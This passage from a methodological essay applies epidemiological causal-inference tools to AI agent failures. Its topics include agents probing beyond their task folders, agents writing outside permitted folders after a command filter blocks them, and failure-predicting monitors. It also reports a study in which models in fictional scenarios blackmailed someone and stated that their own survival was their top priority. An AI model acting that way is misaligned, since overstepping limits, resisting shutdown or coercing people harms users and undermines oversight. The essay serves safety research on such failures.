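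The same problem arises in medicine, where the effects of losing weight depend on whether the cause was exercise or illness. Researchers can avoid it by asking about a change that someone could make. For example, a study could test whether agents would probe less if the task folder held only the necessary files, without having to define curiosity.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

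When nobody has measured a possible common cause, an investigator can at least calculate how strong it would have to be. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, start with two numbers. One is *f*, the largest ratio by which the hidden factor changes the risk of failure. The other is *g*, the largest ratio by which the factor is more common in exposed runs than in unexposed ones. The most that it can inflate a risk ratio is then

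*B* = (*f* × *g*) / (*f* + *g* − 1)

In the invented population, hard tasks have six times the failure risk of easy ones, so *f* is 6. They make up 55.6% of sessions with a block and 12.2% of the others, so *g* is 4.56. Together these give a *B* of 2.86. An investigator who had not measured difficulty but guessed *f* and *g* correctly could divide her risk ratio of 4.69 by 2.86 and conclude that the true ratio, which is 2, is at least 1.64.

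The E-value turns the calculation around. It is the strength that *f* and *g* would both need for the hidden factor to explain the whole association:

E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

A risk ratio of 4.69 has an E-value of 8.9. Difficulty can't explain the whole association, but it still more than doubled the estimate. A high E-value is therefore weak evidence that the estimated size of an effect is right.

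The formula needs a risk ratio, and Jiang and Colditz report an odds ratio. For outcomes that occur in more than 15% of cases, VanderWeele and Ding recommend taking the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. Probing occurred in 18% of tasks, so the risk ratio is about √1.96 = 1.40, and

E-value = 1.40 + √(1.40 × 0.40) = 2.15

A hidden factor could explain the whole association if it were associated with both curiosity and probing by a risk ratio of 2.15 each, beyond the factors already in the model. A weaker factor could not, unless one of its two associations were stronger than 2.15. At the lower limit of the interval, the risk ratio is approximately √1.08, or 1.04, which gives an E-value of only 1.24. A hidden factor that weak could make the result compatible with no effect.

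Taking the square root of the odds ratio gives a conservative estimate of the risk ratio here. If 18% of tasks involve probing and 23% involve curiosity, an odds ratio of 1.96 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.7, which has an E-value of 2.8. The lower confidence limit would still have an E-value of only about 1.3.

Whether 2.15 is large depends on the field. VanderWeele and Ding note that twofold and threefold effects are not particularly common in biomedical and social research, and that factors that affect both exposure and outcome that strongly are rarer still. Effects of this size are common with agents. In LiveClawBench, for example, agents failed three times as often on the hardest group of tasks as on the easiest. A plan to explore could easily double the chance of both curiosity and probing, since both consist of exploring.

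The E-value also ignores how common the hidden factor is. In a simple quantitative bias analysis, the investigator makes explicit guesses instead. Suppose a plan to explore is present in a share *q*₁ of tasks with curiosity and *q*₀ of the others, and multiplies the risk of probing by *f*. The plan then inflates the risk ratio by

[1 + *q*₁(*f* − 1)] / [1 + *q*₀(*f* − 1)]

| Plan present with curiosity | Plan present without curiosity | Plan multiplies probing by | Risk ratio if 1.4 before correction | Risk ratio if 1.7 before correction |
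|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 20% | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A plan could explain nearly all of the association if it is common, but hardly any of it if it is rare. The case-control sample described above would replace the guesses about how common it is with counts. Errors in measurement and selection need separate corrections, because neither the E-value nor this table accounts for them.

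### Negative controls

A negative control outcome can also help reveal a hidden common cause. It is an outcome that the exposure can't affect but the suspected common cause can. If the exposure is associated with it anyway, something other than the exposure's effect must explain the association.

Austin Bradford Hill used this reasoning long before the method had a name. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), he recalls his study of Lancashire cotton mills. Between ages 30 and 60, workers in the dusty cardroom had over three times as much respiratory illness as other workers in the same mills, but no more illness of other kinds. If the cardroom had attracted sickly people, or people who often stayed home from work, other illnesses should have been more common there too.

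For blocked commands, a good negative control outcome is the number of mistakes the agent made before the block, since the block can't have caused them. If sessions with a block at step 30 already had twice as many mistakes by step 29 as comparable sessions without a block, they were probably harder from the start.

To test the claim that curiosity causes probing, the investigator could count unrequested extras, such as charts. Opening an unneeded file shouldn't usually lead an agent to add a chart, but a general tendency to go beyond the task might lead to both. A strong association between opening unneeded files and adding extras would therefore count against the claim. Finding no association would be less informative, because an agent can tend to explore a machine without tending to draw charts.

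### Hill's nine considerations

Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. Here they are for curiosity and probing:

| Consideration | Evidence from Jiang and Colditz |
|---|---|
| Strength | Modest: an odds ratio of 1.96 |
| Consistency (other people, places and methods) | One study in one artificial environment |
| Specificity (no link with unrelated outcomes) | Not tested |
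| Temporality | Good: curiosity came earlier in the task |
| Gradient (more exposure, more of the outcome) | No results on whether opening more files goes with more probing |
| Plausibility | Reasonable: a file can point to other places |
| Coherence with other known facts | Unclear: curiosity declined over time and probing didn't |
| Experiment | None |
| Analogy with known causes | Little to compare it with |

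Hill first considered the strength of an association. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and it was hard to imagine a hidden factor tied closely enough to smoking to explain this. Their death rate from coronary thrombosis was at most twice as high. Hill thought there was good evidence for causation there too, but that other explanations, such as diet or lack of exercise, were much easier to think of. The odds ratio for curiosity is closer to the coronary example, which suggests caution.

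Agents were curious in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the later twelve. If curiosity caused a quarter of all probing, the probing rate should have fallen from about 20% to 17%. The actual rate stayed between 17% and 19%. The expected drop is so small that this result on coherence proves little, particularly because every agent did the tasks in the same order. The later folders may have contained less interesting files, or the later tasks may have given agents more reasons to look elsewhere. Giving each agent the tasks in a random order would have separated the effects of the tasks from the effects of their order.

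Repeating the study in the same environment would improve its precision, but Hill warned that exact repetition can repeat the same error. He gave more weight to similar results from different methods. Logs from real deployments, or a comparison of folders with and without spare files, would therefore add more evidence than running another 200 agents in the same setup.

Hill's nine viewpoints help researchers judge whether another explanation fits the facts equally well. He said that none of them could prove or disprove causation and that none was indispensable, so the table shouldn't be turned into a score.

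### Describing the experiment first

Investigators can also find weak points in a causal claim by describing their ideal experiment, called a target trial, and comparing their data with it. For blocked commands, a session might enter the trial when the agent first issues a command that the filter could refuse. The filter would then refuse or allow the command at random, and the investigator would check for writes outside the folder in the next 20 steps.

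Many of the 82,000 sessions without a block wouldn't be eligible for the trial, because they never contained a command that any filter would refuse. A better comparison than the one used so far would compare the blocked sessions only with sessions in which the agent issued such a command and the filter let it through.

The company may have run something close to this trial by accident. If it installed strict and lenient filter versions on different machines without regard to the tasks, the investigator can compare all sessions on strict machines with all sessions on lenient ones, including sessions with no blocks. Filter version is useful here because it affects blocks and is unrelated to task difficulty, even though it was a poor variable to match on.

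Studies of statins and cancer show how much the description can matter. Several case-control studies had found far less cancer among people who took statins. A later study of 752,469 British adults, which Penning de Vries and Groenwold mention as a rare use of target trials with case-control data, specified a trial of starting statins. In the cohort, starting statins made no difference to colorectal cancer (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.87 to 1.16), and properly drawn case-control samples gave the same result. When the researchers applied the earlier case-control methods to the same records, people with at least five years of statin use seemed to have little more than half the odds of cancer (odds ratio 0.57).

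No trial could assign someone to have already taken statins for five years. Comparing agent runs that contain at least five checks with runs that contain fewer would be the equivalent mistake, and it would reintroduce immortal time bias.

Emulating a target trial doesn't make the groups comparable. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, stresses that doctors choose treatments for reasons that rarely appear in the records, such as a patient's frailty. Vart cites a comparison of emulation studies with the real trials they imitated. Although the researchers had picked trials that seemed possible to imitate, 34% of the estimates disagreed with the trial results.

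Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2023), in *Are Target Trial Emulations (TTEs) the "gold standard" for observational studies?*, describe a study that correctly found that statins reduce deaths, but also found that blood-pressure drugs increase them, contradicting many trials. They recommend combining studies whose likely biases run in opposite directions, and suggest comparing estimates before and after adjustment. A risk ratio that falls from 2.0 to 1.4 would probably fall further with better measurements, while one that falls only to 1.9 is less worrying. Jiang and Colditz report only adjusted odds ratios in their main results, so readers can't make this comparison.

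### New model versions

Even a sound causal estimate may not hold for models outside the study. Jiang and Colditz compare an agent's model to genes because it is fixed at the start and shared with other agents. But a developer can replace the model in every agent at once, and a company then has to decide whether the risk factors found with the old model still apply.

Suppose a new version meets half as many blocks on both easy and hard tasks in the invented population, but each block still doubles the risk. Although each block is as harmful as before, the preventable fraction falls from 25% to 15%. The unadjusted risk ratio also falls, from 4.69 to 4.14, because the mix of tasks among sessions without a block has changed.

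The opposite case is more dangerous. If the new version always asks for permission after a block, so that blocks no longer raise the risk, the unadjusted risk ratio will still be 2.35 because of the hard tasks. A company that tracked only this ratio would conclude that blocks were still causing failures.

The exposure can also change. A new model might read a whole folder with one command where the old one opened files individually, so "opened an unneeded file" would no longer mean the same thing. Jiang and Colditz did not plan to analyse whether the association differed between their nine models, so the average of 1.96 is weak evidence about a tenth model.

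An investigator should therefore repeat the study on each major version, even if only with a small sample, and adjust for difficulty each time. Findings about the environment are probably safer to apply to a new version than findings about behaviour, because a missing permission is the same for every model, although models may respond to it differently.

### Precaution or experiment

Smoking is a strong argument for acting on observational evidence. Nobody could have randomly assigned people to smoke for 30 years, and many people would have died during the wait for such a trial. Hill argued that the decisive question is whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the harm occurs, and that people can sometimes act before they know how the cause produces the harm. He gave the example of a nickel refinery in Wales, where eleven of about a thousand workers and pensioners died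 of nasal cancer in ten years, when less than one death was expected. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, yet Hill thought few people would deny that there was a grave hazard.

By the same reasoning, a company doesn't need proof that curiosity causes probing before it removes unneeded files from task folders. The change takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so little is lost if the association turns out to be spurious. Retraining a model to be less curious needs stronger evidence, because it could make the agent worse at finding things it needs.

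Observational evidence has also been misleading in some well-known cases. Vart writes that early studies found less heart disease among women who took combined hormone therapy after menopause, but randomized trials later found that the therapy increased the risk. Some of the early findings came from the Nurses' Health Study, which Jiang and Colditz use as the model for their own design. A later analysis that measured follow-up from when women began treatment got results consistent with the trials.

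With agents, there is much less reason to accept this uncertainty. A run takes minutes or hours instead of decades, and an investigator can repeat the same task under different conditions. Jiang and Colditz make a good argument against instructing an agent to be curious, which is that the agent would then show obedience and not curiosity. An investigator can avoid this problem by putting spare files in half of the folders at random or, as Zhang suggests, by randomizing what the agent does at a single decision point. Investigators will still need observational studies to find exposures worth testing, and to study failures so rare that an experiment would need an enormous number of runs. But for an odds ratio of 1.96 and an outcome that occurs in 18% of tasks, an experiment is quite feasible.

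## Testing a suspected cause by rerunning the agent

Unlike a researcher studying people, an investigator studying agents can restore a run to an earlier step, change one thing, and let the agent continue from there many times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the continuations will differ, and the share that fail is an estimate of the chance of failure from that step.

Continuations from the same step have the same task, model and history. If a researcher randomly chooses which of them get the suspected cause, any difference in failure rates beyond chance comes from the change she made. A hidden plan to explore could explain the link between curiosity and probing, but if the agent formed that plan before the step, it would be present in both groups.

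### From an odds ratio to an experiment

For blocked commands, the procedure might be:

1. Choose one suspected factor from the case-control result and define it narrowly, such as the filter refusing to let the agent read a settings file.
2. Sample sessions in which the agent tried to read such a file, whatever happened afterwards.
3. Restore each session to the moment before the filter responded, including the files, the running programs and the transcript so far. Use a sealed copy, so that a write outside the folder does no damage.
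4. For each continuation, decide at random whether the filter refuses the command or allows it.
5. Let the agent continue with the same step limit in both groups, and apply the same case definition to both.
6. Compare the failure rates and calculate an interval.

Suppose she restores 20 sessions on hard tasks and continues each one 100 times, 50 times with a refusal and 50 times without.

| | Continuations | Writes outside the folder | Failure rate |
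|---|---|---|---|
| Command refused | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Command allowed | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.8. The risk ratio is 2.0 (1.3 to 3.1).

These intervals apply only to the 20 sessions she restored. If the 30 extra failures all came from two of those sessions, 15 from each, the interval for sessions of this kind in general would run from about −1 to 7 points. Restoring more sessions would then narrow that interval more than continuing the same ones more often.

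### Finding the step where a run goes wrong

Reruns can also show where a failed run lost its chance of success. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 150 software-repair tasks eight times each. They studied 47 failed runs from tasks the agent solved two to six times, because a run on a task the agent never solves has no chance of success to lose.

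They restored each run at its start, at every fifth step up to step 50, and at every tenth step after that, and continued it eight times from each of these steps. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points from one restored step to the next, they also tested the steps in between. They then raised the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest drop. This took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run.

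The step with the largest drop in success rate, called the decisive step, came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. In one run, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a plotting program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before that search and in none of the 32 started after it.

Four language models also read the failed runs and marked the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 162 labels fell on the decisive step, and for 66% of the labels, the measured chance of success didn't drop. Many of the measurements used only 16 continuations on each side, so they could have missed a small drop. But two of the models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

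The judges' labels were less misleading about the average position of the decisive steps than about individual runs. GPT-6.1 Sol identified only three of the decisive steps, but its labels came a median of 23% of the way through, close to the 28% for the decisive steps. Annotators can therefore be roughly right about when runs go wrong and still name the wrong step in most of them.

The location of the decisive step is uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest drop, it found the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. They have more trust in the step from which the upper confidence limit on the success rate stays below 15%, which came a median of six steps after the decisive step.

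### Sudden mistakes and gradual drift

Other researchers describe failure as gradual. Lee found that failed and successful runs did not differ significantly in tool choice until late in the run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) starts from a simple model in which each step succeeds with probability *r*, so a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r* to the power *H*. At 95% per step, a 16-step task would succeed 44% of the time. Mittal tested nine mostly older models on a task that required following a hidden chain by calling a tool. Seven always succeeded with two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16.

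These results conflict less than they seem to. Every failed run in Shen and colleagues' study has a largest drop, but in 30 of the 47, which they call "erosion" failures, no single drop made up half of the total loss. Mittal found that the first error usually came about a third of the way through the run and that agents rarely recovered from it, which is similar to an early decisive step.

The measurements also differ. In Shen and colleagues' runs, 81% of decisive steps and 75% of all steps only read something, so Lee's comparison of tool names would hardly distinguish decisive steps from the rest. The type of task matters too, because one error in Mittal's synthetic tasks can invalidate everything after it, while an agent repairing software can often undo a bad edit.

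Recovery figures based on labelled mistakes need similar care. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that 69.5% of runs with a first mistake never recovered to solve the task. If many of the labelled steps did no damage, these runs often had nothing to recover from at that point and may have failed for another reason.

### Repairing one step

An investigator can correct a step in a failed run and see whether the run then succeeds, instead of restoring the run and leaving the agent to continue. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) did this for failed runs on maths problems, programming tasks and two sets of questions that require web searches. A language model proposed up to three small corrections for each step, and the method counted the step as causally responsible if any of them made the run succeed. The method repaired 555 of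 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%.

This shows that many failures are repairable, but it is weaker evidence about what caused them. Suppose that a failed run would succeed 20% of the time if the agent simply tried again from a given step. With three attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

even if the corrections are useless. Trying three times at each of several steps raises it further.

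The comparison needs a control in which the agent generates the step again without any correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) calls this the null intervention and bases its whole method on it. Even this control can implicate the wrong step, because regenerating step 3 also regenerates every later choice. If the real mistake was at step 10, a new attempt from step 3 will often avoid it, so step 3 looks responsible. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which regenerating still changes the failure rate by more than chance would explain. This rule found the right step in an artificial example with a known answer, but Shah didn't test it on real failures.

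CausalFlow has two further weaknesses. First, on the web-search questions, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, because the researchers could not rerun it exactly. In a manual check of 30 repairs in each set, 91% and 86% were genuine. Second, the model proposing corrections saw the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the results were 21 percentage points lower on the set where the repair rate had been only 21.9%, so most of those repairs seem to have depended on it.

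### Counting rescues and harms

A change can fix some runs and break others, which the average effect doesn't show. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on simulated household tasks. About a quarter of the way through a run, they sometimes showed the agent its observation from two actions earlier instead of the current one. They then continued the run twice from the same state, once normally and once after a "refresh", in which the software checked the surroundings again and showed the agent the result.

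| What the agent had seen | Tasks | Rescued by the refresh | Harmed by it | Change in success, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current information | 106 | 2 | 6 | −3.8 (−9.4 to 0.9) |
| Outdated information | 106 | 17 | 10 | +6.6 (−2.8 to 16.0) |

With outdated information, the refresh changed the outcome of 27 tasks for a net gain of only seven. The agent always chose its most likely next words, so one continuation per group was enough to show what it would do. But with this method, any small change to the input can change what the agent does next, and a single pair of continuations doesn't show how likely each outcome was.

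A second control tested whether the new information helped. In 67 tasks, the software refreshed its view four actions after the outdated information but hid the result from the agent. This still raised the success rate by 10.5 points, compared with 13.4 points for the full refresh, in which the agent saw the result. The hidden refresh also rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued. Asking the agent to plan again, without a refresh, added only 1.5 points. An investigator who tested only the full refresh would probably have attributed the whole gain to the new information.

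Xiao and colleagues then trained a simple policy to decide when a refresh was worthwhile. On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, the policy raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%. It rescued 11 runs that failed without it and caused two to fail that had otherwise succeeded. It beat a policy that refreshed whenever something looked wrong by about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be chance. Three of the four conditions contained a planted error, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

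### When the restored run is a different run

All these experiments depend on restoring the run accurately. Shen and colleagues re-executed every recorded command in a fresh container and compared each result with the original. They could rebuild 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that changed between executions, so the findings apply only to runs predictable enough to rebuild.

Comparing restored copies only with each other can miss differences from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from a benchmark whose tools fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other. But when the tools failed 5% of the time, the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states, and at a 20% failure rate they differed in 20. The saved states left out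 the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that as well removed the differences. None of the differences changed a run's final result, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

An investigator cannot restore the state that existed before an email was delivered, a payment was completed or a public website changed. She can replay recorded responses from a website, but only until the agent requests a page that the original run never opened. For email, payment and web tools, she needs a simulated version or a new experiment that starts from the beginning.

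If an investigator restores a run perfectly but then deletes a mistake from the transcript without repairing the files it damaged, the continuations show only the effect of hiding the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring the effect of the mistake itself by branching before it happens or by changing the transcript and the files together.

### Behaviour the model would not have chosen

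Testing an agent's own behaviour is harder than testing a command filter, because somebody has to make the behaviour happen. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of introducing sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into models' written reasoning in fictional scenarios where a model might blackmail someone. Sentences written by the researchers or taken from other runs barely changed how often the model blackmailed. Sentences the model produced itself at the same point had larger effects, in some cases preventing blackmail completely. A weak effect from a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that the behaviour doesn't matter.

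The same method can show that a suspicious behaviour has little effect. Before choosing blackmail, some models wrote that their own survival was their top priority. Macar and colleagues continued the reasoning 100 times from each sentence and found that removing such statements made almost no difference to the final decision. These statements could still have a high odds ratio in a case-control study.

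Telling the agent to behave in a certain way raises Jiang and Colditz's obedience problem again. If changing the environment isn't enough, the investigator can select continuations in which the model began the behaviour by itself, but anything else in the selected text could also affect the outcome.

Simulated users can undermine an experiment in a similar way. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that plays a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. If one version of the coach uses technical terms, the model may start to play a serious athlete, so the two versions are no longer talking to the same kind of person. As a negative control, they suggest asking the simulated user in both groups about fixed traits, such as race. Investigators who test agents with simulated users should run the same check.

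### Rare unsafe acts

The number of continuations needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. The table shows how many each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk at the usual 5% significance level.

| Failure rate without the factor | With the factor | Continuations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 3% | 6% | 750 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

At a 1% rate, one comparison therefore takes about 4,600 continuations. An increase from 1% to 1.5% would take about 15,500.

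A case-control study can reduce this work by identifying high-risk sessions to restore first. If sessions with several blocked commands on hard tasks have a 10% risk of failure, restoring them requires far fewer continuations than restoring ordinary sessions. The result may not hold outside high-risk sessions.

Developers can also use their own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, keeps the beginning fixed and has a new model write the next response. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports an analysis of about 1.3 million de-identified conversations. That is enough to find quite rare behaviour, but a single response can't show what an agent would do over the next 50 steps. An earlier model wrote the assistant's side of these conversations, so the new model may continue from situations it would never have created.

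### From a confirmed cause to a safeguard

If the reruns confirm that refusals double the risk of a write outside the folder, the company still can't switch off the filter without allowing the commands it is meant to stop. The company might instead use a clearer refusal message or pause the agent after each refusal, but the experiment didn't test either change.

A monitor that predicts failure doesn't solve this problem, however accurate it is. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. It scored an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require several searches, these interventions lowered one agent model's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The other two agent models lost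 up to seven percentage points, and neither improved.

The explanation is again a balance of rescues and harms. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without the intervention, *r* the share of those failures that it rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

so the intervention helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). On simulated household tasks, a pilot with one model gave *p* = 89%, *r* = 12% and *d* = 56%. The threshold was 82%, and the intervention did help, although in the full test the best version only raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

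Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor would have gained only four to eight points on the search questions. In one comparison, the agent succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% with the trained predictor and 49% with interventions at random steps. The high AUROC may also partly reflect the predictor recognising hard tasks, as with the predictors EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues tested, and knowing that a task is hard doesn't tell an agent how to solve it.

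Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, before deploying it. That is sensible, but a pilot can be too small to estimate *d*. With an 11% success rate, one attempt at each of 50 tasks produces only five or six successes that the intervention could turn into failures.

The company also has to decide how many lost tasks it would accept to prevent one unsafe act. Suppose it pauses the agent after every blocked command in the invented population. If this prevents 200 of the 680 unsafe writes but keeps the agent from finishing 5% of the other 17,320 sessions, the company loses 866 tasks, or about four for every unsafe write prevented. That may be acceptable if the writes can destroy data, but not if they mostly create temporary files.

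### A randomised trial in deployment

Reruns can't show how real users respond to a safeguard, or how it works with tools that nobody can restore to an earlier state. The company can find out by turning the safeguard on in a random half of its sessions. If the safeguard removed all the extra risk that blocked commands cause, then among 100,000 sessions, the half without it would have about 670 unsafe writes and the half with it about 500. The 95% interval around the difference of 170 would run from about 100 to 240.

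A more efficient design randomizes only the sessions in which a command is blocked. The software detects blocked commands in every session, and after the first one it randomly decides whether the safeguard acts for the rest of that session. The comparison then covers only the 18,000 sessions with a block, with about 340 unsafe writes in one group and 170 in the other, and the interval for the difference narrows to about 125 to 215. The company should count every session in its assigned group, even if the safeguard failed to work.

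If users or agents carry habits or notes from one session to the next, the company should randomly assign whole customers rather than individual sessions, which will usually require more sessions. It should measure completed tasks as well as unsafe writes, and keep its existing protections in both groups. This kind of trial measures the safeguard's net effect but can't identify which sessions the safeguard prevented from failing, so reruns remain useful for finding out why it works or fails.
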